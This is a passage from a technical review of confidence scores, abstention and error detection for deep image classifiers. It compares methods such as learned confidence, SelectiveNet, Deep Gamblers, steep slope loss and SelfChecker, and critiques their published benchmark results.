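| SVHN, DenseNet | 12.2 | 4.2 | 97.3 | 98.9 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 15.7 | 5.3 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| SVHN, VGG13 | 14.2 | 4.3 | 97.3 | 99.2 |

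The learned score is better in every row. DeVries and Taylor also compared it with ODIN, a method that divides the logits by a large constant and slightly alters each image to raise the probability of the predicted class. With a similar alteration to raise c, the learned score beat ODIN in five of six comparisons. The exception was the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, where it accepted 16.2% of unfamiliar images, against 7.8% for ODIN. DeVries and Taylor chose the size of the alteration using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection, so the comparison does not show how either method would perform on unanticipated kinds of image.

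Choosing a cut-off raises the same problem. A hospital can't collect photographs of a disease it doesn't know about, so DeVries and Taylor suggest using the cut-off that best separates the classifier's right and wrong predictions on held-out familiar images. They measured detection error, the average of the share of familiar images rejected and the share of unfamiliar images accepted. For the CIFAR-10 VGG13, the learned score's detection error rose from 9.1% with the ideal cut-off to 10.8% with the one chosen on familiar images, still better than MSP's 12.3%. For the DenseNet, it rose from 10.9% to 12.7%, while MSP's rose only from 11.6% to 11.8%, so the learned score went from slightly better than MSP to worse.

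### Why a cut-off does not carry over to another model

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British consultancy Adelard, wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning and examined DeVries and Taylor's method as a possible run-time check. They warned that c is not a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1, because changing the budget, λ or the form of the penalty rescales it.

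For example, retraining with β = 0.5 instead of 0.3 would move the typical training confidence from 0.74 to 0.61, even if the classifier made the same predictions. A hospital that kept its cut-off of 0.80 would send many more photographs to the dermatologist. In a small experiment by DeVries and Taylor with points in a plane, adding noise to the data while keeping the budget fixed also raised the lowest confidence the network gave anywhere. None of this affects the ranking of predictions within one model, but a score of 0.7 from one model need not indicate the same risk as 0.7 from another.

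Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that engineers need extensive testing to justify a cut-off and must repeat it whenever the model changes. They question the budget, which requires a network to have a fixed amount of uncertainty, because confidence should be high on every example if the classes are very clearly separated. They are also concerned that one fault can spoil both the prediction and the score, since the same network produces them. They consider a learned score useful as one part of a safety argument but unlikely to be enough by itself.

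### Remaining error in the Fraunhofer comparison

If the scale of c is arbitrary, a safety requirement has to specify what happens at the chosen cut-off. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger et al., 2020) proposes two measures for this. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs on which the system is wrong but confident enough to act, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share on which it is right and confident enough to act. In the earlier example of ten predictions, a cut-off of 0.85 accepts seven right predictions and one wrong one, so the remaining accuracy rate is 70% and the remaining error rate is 10%. A system that never acts has zero remaining error but also zero remaining accuracy.

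Henne and colleagues compared DeVries and Taylor's method with MSP, Monte Carlo dropout, evidential deep learning and deep ensembles. Evidential deep learning replaces the softmax with an output that represents the amount of evidence for each class, and deep ensembles average the predictions of several separately trained networks. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 43-class set of German traffic signs, and reported results on a separate test set.

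Deep ensembles of seven networks gave the best trade-off on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, learned confidence was a strong second. The remaining error there can fall from almost 12% to 2% if a remaining accuracy of 75% is acceptable, but Henne and colleagues do not say which method this describes. On traffic signs, learned confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and MSP performed similarly, although MSP could not reach remaining errors as low as the others. On MNIST, the error was already about 0.3%, and Henne and colleagues caution that the differences often amount to only a few images.

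Learned confidence also gave low scores to most wrong predictions and to some right ones, which leaves a wide range of usable cut-offs. Henne and colleagues consider learned confidence and deep ensembles the two most promising methods and suggest combining them. Unlike an ensemble, learned confidence needs only one pass through one network, an advantage in a car with limited computing power.

However, their comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. Henne and colleagues ran everything on both a six-layer network and the much deeper VGG16, but they report learned confidence on VGG16, where it worked considerably better, and most of the other results on the small network. MSP was much more useful on the small network. On traffic signs, the small network with MSP gave roughly the same trade-off as VGG16 with learned confidence, except at the lowest error rates. On CIFAR-10, learned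 confidence may have a real advantage, but that advantage was obtained with a larger network.

### SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers

With learned confidence, the engineer chooses a cut-off after training. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) instead includes the decision to abstain in the training objective. The engineer sets a target coverage before training, say 80%, and the network learns to be as accurate as possible on the 80% of inputs it answers. The network has three outputs that share the same earlier layers. f predicts the class, g gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether to answer, and h also predicts the class but is used only in training.

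The loss for f and g is the average prediction loss weighted by g, or Σ ℓᵢgᵢ / Σ gᵢ. If four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, the plain average is 0.575. With g at 1 for the three easy examples and 0.2 for the hard one, the weighted average is 0.22. The mean of g is 0.8, which meets the target. If it fell short, the loss would grow by 32 times the square of the shortfall.

This objective can cause overfitting. Early in training, before the network has learned accurate low-level features, it could settle on an arbitrary 80% of the training set and fit only those examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv added h to prevent this. h is trained with an ordinary classification loss on every training example, and this loss has the same weight as the loss for f and g.

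Another form of overfitting appears when an engineer sets the coverage on training data. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose an MSP cut-off that accepted 70% of CIFAR-10 training images, but it accepted only 60.2% of test images because the classifier is less confident on images it has not seen. SelectiveNet, trained for 70% coverage, accepted 77.3%. Across six coverage targets, the average gap between target and actual coverage was 12.0 points for MSP and 3.6 for SelectiveNet. Both methods are easy to correct by setting the cut-off at the score that the desired share of held-out images exceeds, and these images need no labels. Under Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound, 5,000 images are enough to bring coverage within 1.9 points of the target with 95% probability. The bound does not cover the accuracy of the accepted predictions.

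*Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) explains that g only weights the examples during training, whereas in use the network either answers or abstains. To address this mismatch, the paper proposes a training method that makes yes-or-no selections from the start.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, avoided a separate selection head by adding one more class, which stands for abstaining. They treat classification as betting on a horse race. The network divides its money among the classes and can hold some back, and a winning bet pays o times the stake. The loss is

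L = −log(p(true class) + p(abstain) / o)

If the network assigns 0.2 to the true class and 0.6 to abstaining, with o = 2.2, the loss is 0.75, compared with 1.61 if abstaining earned no credit. As with DeVries and Taylor's hints, the network can reduce its loss by signalling uncertainty. The best strategy is to put all the probability on abstaining when no class has a probability above 1/o, which is about 45% here. Training can collapse when o is low. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with o below 6.3 learned to abstain on every input, so Liu and colleagues had to train them with the ordinary loss for the first 100 passes through the data.

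The table shows the percentage error of VGG-16 networks on answered CIFAR-10 test images. Liu and colleagues took the figures for MSP and SelectiveNet from Geifman and El-Yaniv.

| Coverage | MSP | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers, o = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

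Both methods beat MSP at most levels of coverage, but the lower rows depend on very few errors. At 70% coverage the network classifies 7,000 of the 10,000 test images, and the three error rates correspond to about 29, 22 and 30 mistakes. Such small numbers can mislead model selection, as Liu and colleagues describe. On a set of cat and dog photographs, the value of o that did best on validation data at 80% coverage was one of the worst on the test set.

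Training SelectiveNet separately for each coverage level also seems to reduce error only slightly. Geifman and El-Yaniv took the network they had trained for 80% coverage and adjusted its cut-off to reach other levels. Its error was 0.34% at 70% coverage and 2.40% at 90%, compared with 0.32% and 2.43% for networks trained for those levels. Larger adjustments increased error more, and the network trained for 70% had an error of 2.65% at 90%.

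### Abstention output or better classifier

The 100% row of the table suggests that part of the Deep Gamblers network's lead at lower coverage comes from better classification, since it makes fewer errors than the ordinary network even before either abstains. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the comparison. They also point out that the ideal abstention score can be calculated from the class probabilities without training. They think the main benefit of the loss is that the network learns better internal features.

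In 2022 experiments, selecting predictions by the classifier's own class scores instead of the trained abstention output improved selection by a clear margin at every coverage and on every dataset, with no extra computation. The network's advantage over an ordinary one must therefore come from the classifier that the special loss produces, not from the abstention output. Adding an entropy term to the loss improved the results further. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes this combination of a SelectiveNet-style loss and selection by maximum softmax probability among the methods it compares.

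A change that makes a classifier more accurate doesn't always make it better at abstaining. Label smoothing often raises accuracy but can worsen ranking, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' tests. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) traced the damage to the loss gradients, which push the largest logit down more when a prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. They recovered the lost performance by normalising the logits after training. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) reports that a similar correction works on many classifiers. This correction divides the logits by a measure of their overall size and uses the largest result as the confidence score. It needs some held-out data for tuning but no retraining.

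A theorem in *Know When to Abstain* (2025) shows that no other score can select better than MSP if MSP equals the true probability of a correct prediction for every input. Real networks often fail this condition, so a better score may exist, but the 2022 results suggest that training an abstention output jointly with the classifier is a poor way to get one. New training losses for abstention continue to appear, and *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) still discusses SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers as established approaches. A fair test of such a method has to compare its abstention score with the MSP of the same trained network.

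## Estimators built for rare errors and changed data

When a classifier is right 95% of the time, an estimator that labels every prediction correct is 95% accurate but catches no errors. Training on cross-entropy instead of accuracy solves only part of this problem. An estimator with no information about individual predictions minimises cross-entropy by giving them all a score of 0.95. If it can identify a group of photographs on which the classifier is wrong 25% of the time, five times the overall rate, the best score for that group is 0.75. The lower score helps with ranking but is still above a cut-off of 0.5, so even a perfectly calibrated estimator may flag no errors at that cut-off.

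Raising the cut-off to 0.80 fixes this without retraining. A higher cut-off doesn't help if the estimator has learned too little from the few errors to rank predictions well. AUROC distinguishes these two problems because it does not depend on a cut-off.

### Steep slope loss

Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, made it much more expensive for the estimator to trust a wrong prediction than to distrust a right one. Their estimator outputs a number z, which is positive when it accepts a prediction and negative when it flags one. They squash z into s = z / (1 + |z|), which lies between −1 and 1, and use this loss:

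- for a right prediction, exp(−α⁺s) − exp(−α⁺)
- for a wrong prediction, exp(α⁻s) − exp(−α⁻)

Training pushes s towards 1 for right predictions and −1 for wrong ones, the values at which the loss is zero. (The published equation has the sign of s reversed in both terms, which would push s the opposite way, so the version here follows the paper's description.) In the main experiment α⁺ is 1 and α⁻ is 3, so fully trusting a wrong prediction gives a loss of 20.0 and fully distrusting a right one gives a loss of 2.4.

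These constants also make the estimator flag predictions at a lower risk of error. For a group of predictions with error rate e, the best s is negative when e is above α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻), which is 25% here, compared with 50% for cross-entropy. The estimator therefore catches some of the extra errors because its cut-off is stricter, and any estimator with a good ranking could use such a cut-off.

Luo and colleagues tested the loss on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They fine-tuned estimators on the 1.2 million training images and tested them on 50,000 validation images. The table gives percentages for an estimator built on a vision transformer (ViT), averaged over three runs. The middle columns are for a ViT classifier with 83.9% accuracy, and the last is for a ResNet-50 classifier with 68.7%.

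| Training loss | AUROC, ViT | Right predictions accepted, ViT | Errors flagged, ViT | AUROC, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6 | 99.99 | 0.02 | 51.2 |
| Focal loss | 52.4 | 99.2 | 1.4 | 51.3 |
| TCP | 60.1 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 66.2 |
| Steep slope | 73.7 | 87.5 | 38.3 | 74.3 |

With the steep slope loss, the system acts on 83% of the ViT's predictions, and its accuracy on them is 88.1% instead of 83.9%. The zero for TCP is partly due to Luo and colleagues flagging a prediction only when its score fell below 1/K, here 1/1000. The AUROC column is the fairer comparison, and the steep slope loss still leads clearly there.

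Luo and colleagues attribute the failure of the other losses to overfitting, but their evidence does not establish this. They report no scores on the training images, and they trained each estimator for only one pass over those images, so the cause may be underfitting. The labels could also be a cause, because they come from the classifier's own training images. The paper's generalisation bound doesn't show overfitting either. If it covers every network with 86 million 32-bit weights, about the size of this ViT, it allows a gap of over 500 between training loss and true loss, although the loss can't exceed about 20.

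Simpler remedies for imbalance recover much of the gain. Class-balanced weighting, which gives more weight to the rarer label, raised the AUROC of cross-entropy on the ViT classifier from 51.6% to 65.6%, and focal loss reached 69.5%. On the ResNet-50 classifier, weighted focal loss reached 73.8%, against 74.2% for the steep slope loss in the same comparison. But weighted focal loss flagged only 21% of the errors, while the steep slope loss flagged 68%, so counting flagged errors at a fixed cut-off exaggerates the difference between the two losses.

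The ImageNet comparison omits MSP, so it cannot show whether the estimator improves on that baseline. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 91.5% for MSP, 92.1% for TCP and 92.2% for the steep slope loss. On MNIST, the classifier made about 90 errors, and the steep slope estimator flagged none of them at its standard cut-off.

The AUPR-Error figures for ImageNet are also unreliable. The steep slope estimator gets 10.3%, while random scores would get about 16%, which is the ViT's error rate. Luo and colleagues attribute the low figure to the share of predictions on each side of the cut-off, but AUPR-Error depends only on how the scores rank the predictions. A reversed ranking would produce such low values, so the calculation may have used the scores in the wrong order.

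### Training on differences between batches

The steep slope loss deals with one imbalance, which engineers set through two constants. Qu and colleagues instead vary the share of errors during training, and the kind of input as well. They use meta-learning, which here means judging each training step by how well it carries over to different data. One step works as follows:

1. Build a virtual training batch and a virtual test batch, both from the training set. In odd-numbered steps, the test batch contains a randomly chosen share of right predictions, anywhere from 0 to 100%. In even-numbered steps, the two batches contain different kinds of image. To find these kinds, Qu and colleagues sort images into six clusters by the mean and spread of the values in the estimator's feature maps, which reflect visual style.
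2. Take a trial step on the training batch, φ′ = φ − α∇L_train(φ), where φ stands for the estimator's weights and α for the learning rate.
3. Measure the loss of the trial weights on the test batch, L_test(φ′).
4. Return to the original weights and adjust them to reduce L_train(φ) + L_test(φ′).

For a small α, L_test(φ′) is approximately L_test(φ) − α ∇L_test(φ)·∇L_train(φ). The second term reduces the total when a step that lowers the loss on one batch also lowers it on the other. If graininess predicts errors in one cluster of pictures but not in another, learning to rely on it does not produce this reduction.

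The main experiments use depth estimation, where the task model estimates the distance to every point in a street photograph. Qu and colleagues count an estimate as right if it is within 25% of the true distance. In KITTI, a dataset of German street scenes, 99.8% of the training labels are "right". They added their training method to SLURP, an existing estimator for tasks with numerical outputs, and compared it with standard remedies on the same network. The strongest remedy combined resampling, which changes how often each label appears, with Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples. The table shows AUROC in per cent.

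| Estimator trained on | Tested on | SLURP | With resampling and Mixup | With meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 89.5 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| KITTI | Cityscapes | 40.0 | 43.1 | 60.1 |
| KITTI, then Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 84.9 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| KITTI, then Cityscapes | Cityscapes, thickest fog | 80.1 | 85.3 | 93.8 |
| KITTI, then Cityscapes | Cityscapes, heaviest rain | 85.7 | 87.7 | 90.9 |

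Meta-learning barely improved SLURP's results on familiar KITTI images. On Cityscapes, a collection from other cities, SLURP ranked predictions worse than chance until it had trained on Cityscapes images. Meta-learning that varied both the share of errors and the kind of image raised its score there to 60.1%, compared with 51.9% for TCP and 50.1% for deep ensembles. Varying only the share of errors gave 50.9%, and varying only the kind of image gave 52.4%.

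Another ablation kept the virtual batches but removed the trial step, so training minimised the loss on both batches together. In thick fog, this version reached an AUROC of 82.9%, 2.8 points above SLURP, while the full method was 13.7 points above it. Most of the improvement therefore comes from evaluating the trial step on different data.

For image classification, the gains are smaller, except on ImageNet. Adding meta-learning to TCP on CIFAR-10 raised AUROC from 92.12% to 92.26% and AUPR-Error from 49.9% to 50.3%. Corbière and colleagues found larger differences between runs of ConfidNet on SVHN. On MNIST, the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate fell from 3.3% to 2.2%, a difference of one digit among about 90 errors. On ImageNet, meta-learning raised the AUROC of the steep slope estimator from 73.7% to 78.6%, but this comparison again omits MSP. None of these classification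 tests used deliberately shifted images.

### A monitor for average accuracy

An engineer may want to know how accurate a classifier is on a new dataset without needing to know which predictions are wrong. Shao, Yang and Ren (2020) built an estimator for this purpose in *Increasing Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks via Accuracy Monitoring*. It uses only the classifier's softmax probabilities, so a customer can run it without access to the classifier's weights or training data.

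The monitor is a small network with two hidden layers. Shao and colleagues first train 20 copies on correctness labels from a related public dataset. They then run the copies on the user's data, pick the 1% of examples on which the copies are least certain, and have people label them. They use these labels to retrain the last two layers of each copy. A prediction counts as right if a copy gives it a score of at least 0.5. Each copy's accuracy estimate is the share of predictions that count as right, and the final estimate is the average over the copies. The method is closer to an ensemble, because each copy has its own starting weights and training run, though Shao and colleagues call it Monte Carlo dropout.

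They tested it on a VGG16 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with monitors pre-trained on 9,000 images from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes. The "MSP with cut-off" column counts predictions above a threshold chosen on the pre-training data. All values are percentages.

| Test data | True accuracy | Monitor | MSP with cut-off | Average MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.56 | 93.13 | 89.07 | 97.56 |
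| CINIC-10 | 76.17 | 76.91 | 75.74 | 94.43 |
| STL-10 | 63.04 | 63.43 | 71.05 | 93.19 |
| Adversarial images | 37.80 | 38.66 | 50.35 | 78.81 |

The monitor's estimate is within one point of the true accuracy in every test. MSP with a cut-off is slightly closer on CINIC-10, the dataset used to set its threshold, but is off by 8 points on STL-10 and by almost 13 on images altered to fool the classifier. In four ImageNet tests with two other classifiers, the monitor's errors range from 0.05 to 0.74 points, and MSP with a cut-off does better in one.

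A simple alternative is to label a random 1% of the data and count the errors. In 100 trials on STL-10, the estimates ranged from 53% to 74%. The comparison favours the monitor because Shao and colleagues compared the full range of 100 random samples with a single labelled sample for their own method. The 20 copies also varied on STL-10, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so an error of 0.4 points may be partly luck.

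The monitor can estimate average accuracy correctly while misjudging many individual predictions. Suppose 63 of 100 predictions are right, and the monitor rejects 15 of those but accepts 15 wrong ones. Its accuracy estimate is still 63%, although it has misjudged 30 predictions. Shao and colleagues found that the monitor separated right from wrong predictions about as well as MSP on the image collections. On STL-10, for instance, its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.797, against 0.792 for MSP. On three of four traffic-sign datasets, it outperformed MSP by 2 to 9 points.

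The traffic-sign results are less independent than they appear, because Shao and colleagues pre-trained the monitors on images that they also used for testing. The pre-training set, which contained rotated and shifted signs, was one of the four test sets. It also supplied 60% of another test set and the unaltered half of a third.

### Adaptive Confidence Regularization

More recent work applies simulated failures to classifiers that combine several kinds of input. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, studied networks that recognise actions from video and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves between frames. Their network makes a prediction from each input alone as well as a combined prediction. They found that when the combined prediction was wrong, its MSP was more often lower than that of at least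 one single-input prediction, with increases of 22% to 52% depending on the dataset.

Adaptive Confidence Regularization (ACR) penalises this drop during training:

L = ½ [max(0, conf₁ − conf) + max(0, conf₂ − conf)]

Here conf is the combined confidence, and conf₁ and conf₂ are the confidences from the single inputs. If these are 0.60, 0.85 and 0.50, the penalty is 0.125. The network could lower the penalty by becoming more confident in its errors, but this would raise the ordinary classification loss. Liu and colleagues argue that training instead reduces the single input's excess confidence. On HMDB51, a collection of film and YouTube clips, adding the penalty lowered the average confidence of wrong predictions from 0.80 to 0.63, while the average for correct predictions stayed near 0.95.

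The method also creates artificial failures by swapping between 32 and 256 video features with optical-flow features. The training target for these examples gives part of the probability to an extra "outlier" class. With 64 swapped features, the true class gets 0.75 and the outlier class gets 0.25.

At inference, ACR drops the outlier class and uses the MSP of the remaining classes as its score. It is therefore a method for training the classifier and needs no separate estimator. On four datasets, its AUROC was 1.7 to 3.7 points higher than that of a conventionally trained classifier, and its accuracy was 0.2 to 2.8 points higher. On HMDB51, the penalty alone raised AUROC from 88.3% to 90.3%, the exchanged features alone raised it to 90.6%, and both together raised it to 92.0%.

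Some of the larger gains are measured on few errors. On HAC, a set of clips of people, animals and cartoon characters, the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate fell from 66.7% to 39.4%. The accuracies and error rates imply a test set of about 218 clips, so accepted errors fell from 26 out of 39 to 13 out of 33. On HMDB51, the best result from the search over penalty weights is identical to the headline result, so tuning and test data may overlap.

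### Simulated shifts and real ones

These methods rest on the assumption that an estimator that works under artificial changes will also work under those that occur in use. Qu and colleagues state a weak form of it, in which the batches don't have to imitate the conditions of use and only have to differ enough that cues specific to one batch stop working. But regrouping a dataset can't expose a cue that is present throughout it, such as the image grain from a hospital's only camera.

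| Work | Changes used in training | Changes used in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | None | Altered style, adversarial changes, four kinds of blur |
| Qu and colleagues | Different shares of errors, clusters of training images | A different street dataset, artificial fog and rain |
| Shao and colleagues | 1% of the test data, with labels | Other photo collections, adversarial changes, altered signs |
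| Liu and colleagues (ACR) | Features exchanged between inputs | Five artificial corruptions of the video |

Luo and colleagues' test is independent of training because they trained their estimator without altered images. Its AUROC fell from 73.7% on ordinary images to between 64% and 71% on altered ones, but stayed above that of the other losses. The share of errors flagged at the cut-off varied widely with the type of change, and was 81% on images with altered style and 24% on adversarial ones. The classifier was right on only 6% of the adversarial images, and about 93% of the predictions that the estimator accepted on those images were wrong.

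Qu and colleagues' results offer the most direct comparison between simulated and real changes. After training on Cityscapes, their estimator had an AUROC of 91% to 94% in artificial fog and rain. When they moved it from KITTI to Cityscapes without training it on Cityscapes, it reached only 60%. The two experiments differ in more than the kind of shift, since the first estimator had already learned from Cityscapes scenes. Still, anyone judging by the fog results alone would have greatly overestimated how well the estimator performs on a new dataset. SLURP's AUROC even rose as the fog thickened, from 78.8% in the lightest fog to 80.1% in the thickest.

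In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the monitor learned from labelled examples of the same data on which it made its estimate. They excluded those examples from the estimate, so the experiments are a fair test of adaptation, but they don't test what happens when the data change again after labelling. Shao and colleagues also tracked accuracy across 100 batches of STL-10 images, but they drew every batch at random from the same collection, so the batches differed only by chance.

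Liu and colleagues tested ACR on video corrupted by blur, frost, brightness changes, pixelation and compression, each at its strongest level. None of these corruptions had appeared in training. ACR had a lower area under the risk–coverage curve than the alternatives in most cases. However, the test corrupted only the video and left the optical flow clean. Optical flow records motion in the same video, so frost on a real lens would probably damage both inputs and leave the classifier without a clean one.

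Under a real shift, the labels needed to check the estimator are often missing. In *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) predicted nitrogen oxide emissions for 57 turbines but had emissions measurements for only one. They trained a confidence output together with the prediction, using exp(−e/5) as its target, where e is the absolute error. On the measured turbine, the average error was 0.202 over all predictions and 0.070 over the most confident tenth.

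On the other 56 turbines, confidence was lower and the prediction intervals were about eight times as wide, as they should be on unfamiliar machines. Potts and colleagues also combined confidence with three other signals into a trust score, which they fitted to errors on the measured turbine. The score put 45% of the samples from the unmeasured turbines in its highest category. These samples had an average of about one input outside the range seen on the measured turbine, compared with 0.08 for the measured turbine's own samples in that category. Potts and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check the errors on the unmeasured turbines and propose to validate the score when measurements from more turbines become available.

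## SelfChecker and an attempt to replicate it

SelfChecker looks for a classifier's errors by comparing its hidden layers with its final output, and raises an alarm if most of the hidden layers indicate a different class. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) bases the method on an earlier finding that a network can reach the right answer in a hidden layer and lose it before the final layer. SelfChecker needs no second neural network and leaves the classifier unchanged.

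### From activations to an alarm

Preparation starts with the classifier's training images. For each class and each layer, SelfChecker collects the activations that images of that class produce in that layer. It shortens the lists by averaging over parts of the convolutional layers and dropping neurons whose values hardly vary. It then uses kernel density estimation to work out which activations are typical of the class. This method puts a small bell curve K on each of the m training examples and combines the curves into one density:

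f(x) = (1 / mh) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

The constant h sets the width of the curves. Suppose a layer of the hospital's classifier had a single neuron, with activations of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for three benign lesions and 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 for three malignant ones. With h = 0.2, a new photograph with an activation of 1.5 has a density of 0.83 under "benign" and 0.03 under "malignant", so SelfChecker assigns "benign" to this layer.

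At run time, SelfChecker assigns a class to each of a chosen set of layers and counts how many of these classes differ from the classifier's output. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 1. SelfChecker assigns the classes 1, 6 and 6 to the network's three convolutional layers and raises an alarm because two of the three differ from the output. Xiao and colleagues describe the rule as a majority, but in their pseudocode a tie is enough to raise an alarm.

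SelfChecker then uses further sets of layers to choose a replacement class, which it also uses to check the alarm. If the replacement matches the network's original choice, SelfChecker cancels any alarm. If the replacement differs and there was no alarm, it raises one. For a 20-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, this check cut false alarms from 323 to 91. SelfChecker still caught 376 of the 726 errors, down from 402 without the check.

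### Choosing layers on validation data

The densities come from training images, but SelfChecker chooses its layers on separate validation images, and this is where it can overfit. For each class, it takes the validation images that the network assigns to that class and tries every possible combination of layers. It keeps the combination with the highest F1-score, which is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

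where TP is the number of errors caught, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of errors missed.

The number of combinations doubles with every layer. There are 255 for the 8-layer network that Xiao and colleagues tested, 65,535 for the 16-layer VGG-16, and more than a million for the 20-layer ResNet-20. ResNet-20 classifies 69.5% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. With 10,000 validation images and 100 classes, SelfChecker has about 100 images per class, including about 30 errors, to choose among a million combinations. Many combinations are nearly the same, so the effective choice is smaller, but some will still score well on 30 errors by luck.

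Xiao and colleagues measured performance on a third set of images, the test images, so choices that did well on the validation images by luck do not inflate their results. Such choices would make the F1-score higher on validation images than on test images, but the paper doesn't give the validation scores. It compares the chosen layers with two alternatives on test images, with the second check switched off. The table shows the results for VGG-16 on Fashion-MNIST, in per cent.

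| Layers used | Errors caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same number as chosen | 44.8 | 5.1 | 40.4 |
| All | 33.4 | 2.5 | 39.3 |
| Chosen on validation data | 50.7 | 3.5 | 49.9 |

The choice of layers clearly carries over to new images here. On a network that steers a car, the F1-score rose only from 7.0 with all layers to 7.2 with the chosen ones.

The replacement classes need more validation data, because SelfChecker picks layers for each pair of predicted and replacement classes. Accepting the replacements raised accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points on the ten-class datasets, but lowered it by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. Xiao and colleagues found that replacements helped only with more than 200 validation images per class. CIFAR-100 has 100 per class, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They point out that choosing among 100 classes is also harder,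 so having fewer validation images per class may not fully explain the drop.

### The comparison with ConfidNet

Xiao and colleagues compared SelfChecker with ConfidNet, SelfOracle and Dissector on ten combinations of network and dataset. SelfOracle was designed for video from self-driving cars, and Dissector trains small classifiers on the hidden layers. The table shows percentages averaged over the ten combinations.

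| Monitor | Errors caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 10.65 | 5.31 | 10.25 |
| Dissector | 60.13 | 7.72 | 57.83 |
| ConfidNet | 54.30 | 4.00 | 59.30 |
| SelfChecker | 60.56 | 2.04 | 68.07 |

SelfChecker had the highest F1-score in all ten cases, but the share of errors it caught ranged from 42% to 84%. Some of its leads depend on very few errors. An 8-layer network made 64 errors on the MNIST test digits, and SelfChecker caught about one more of them than ConfidNet, though it also had fewer false alarms (measured as a share of correct predictions).

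Xiao and colleagues attribute ConfidNet's weaker results to overfitting caused by too few training errors, a concern ConfidNet's NeurIPS reviewers had also raised. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. Testing it would require counting each classifier's training errors or training a version of ConfidNet on held-out images.

Xiao and colleagues used the validation images to set a single cut-off for ConfidNet, whereas SelfChecker used the images' correctness labels to choose layers for every class. SelfChecker therefore learned much more from errors on images the classifier had not been trained on. Some of its lead may come from this extra information, but the comparison can't show how much.

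The results do not include MSP. Xiao and colleagues rejected it because 75% of the errors of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 had an MSP above 0.70, and 63% had one above 0.80. A cut-off of 0.70 would therefore miss most errors, but a higher cut-off might catch them if nearly all the correct predictions score above 0.99. MSP ranked predictions well for Corbière and colleagues' VGG-16 on the same dataset. It is therefore still unknown whether SelfChecker improves on MSP when MSP is used with its best cut-off.

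SelfChecker is also slower, taking about 35 milliseconds per image compared with about 1 for ConfidNet. It assumes that the training and validation images resemble the images it is used on. Xiao and colleagues report that it performed about as well after they added slight random noise to the test images, but give no figures. They left deliberately manipulated inputs to a follow-up, *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment* (2022).

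### Rerunning SelfChecker and DeepInfer

A second group, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), tried to reproduce these results in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*. They reran SelfChecker and a newer tool, DeepInfer, first on the data each tool came with and then on the other's. They added a third tool, Prophecy, which two of the study's four authors had helped create for other purposes.

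DeepInfer, presented by Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, relies much less on labelled examples than SelfChecker does. It starts from a condition on the network's output, such as a value of at least 0.95, and works backwards through the weights, layer by layer, to find conditions on each input feature. It uses a least-squares approximation because a layer's computation usually can't be inverted exactly. DeepInfer sets a threshold from the average number of violations of these conditions on validation data, then compares each new input's violations with that threshold to decide whether to trust the prediction. Ahmed and colleagues report a recall of 0.98 and an F1-score of 0.84 on their more accurate models, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker.

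The study covered 30 networks. DeepInfer's replication package supplied 29 small ones for tabular data: 12 for a bank's marketing campaign, 9 for credit risk, 4 for house prices and 4 for diabetes. SelfChecker's package contained only one network, a CIFAR-10 classifier that correctly classifies 8,045 of the 10,000 test images.

The study reproduced SelfChecker's result on that network. In the rerun, SelfChecker caught 63.99% of the errors, raised false alarms on 2.97% of the correct predictions, and had an F1-score of 72.63%. The comparable original figures are those for the same network (61.89%, 2.04% and 72.69%), not the averages in the table above. The rerun caught about 40 more errors and raised about 75 more false alarms. The package did not include the nine other combinations behind the 60.56% average, so the study could not check them.

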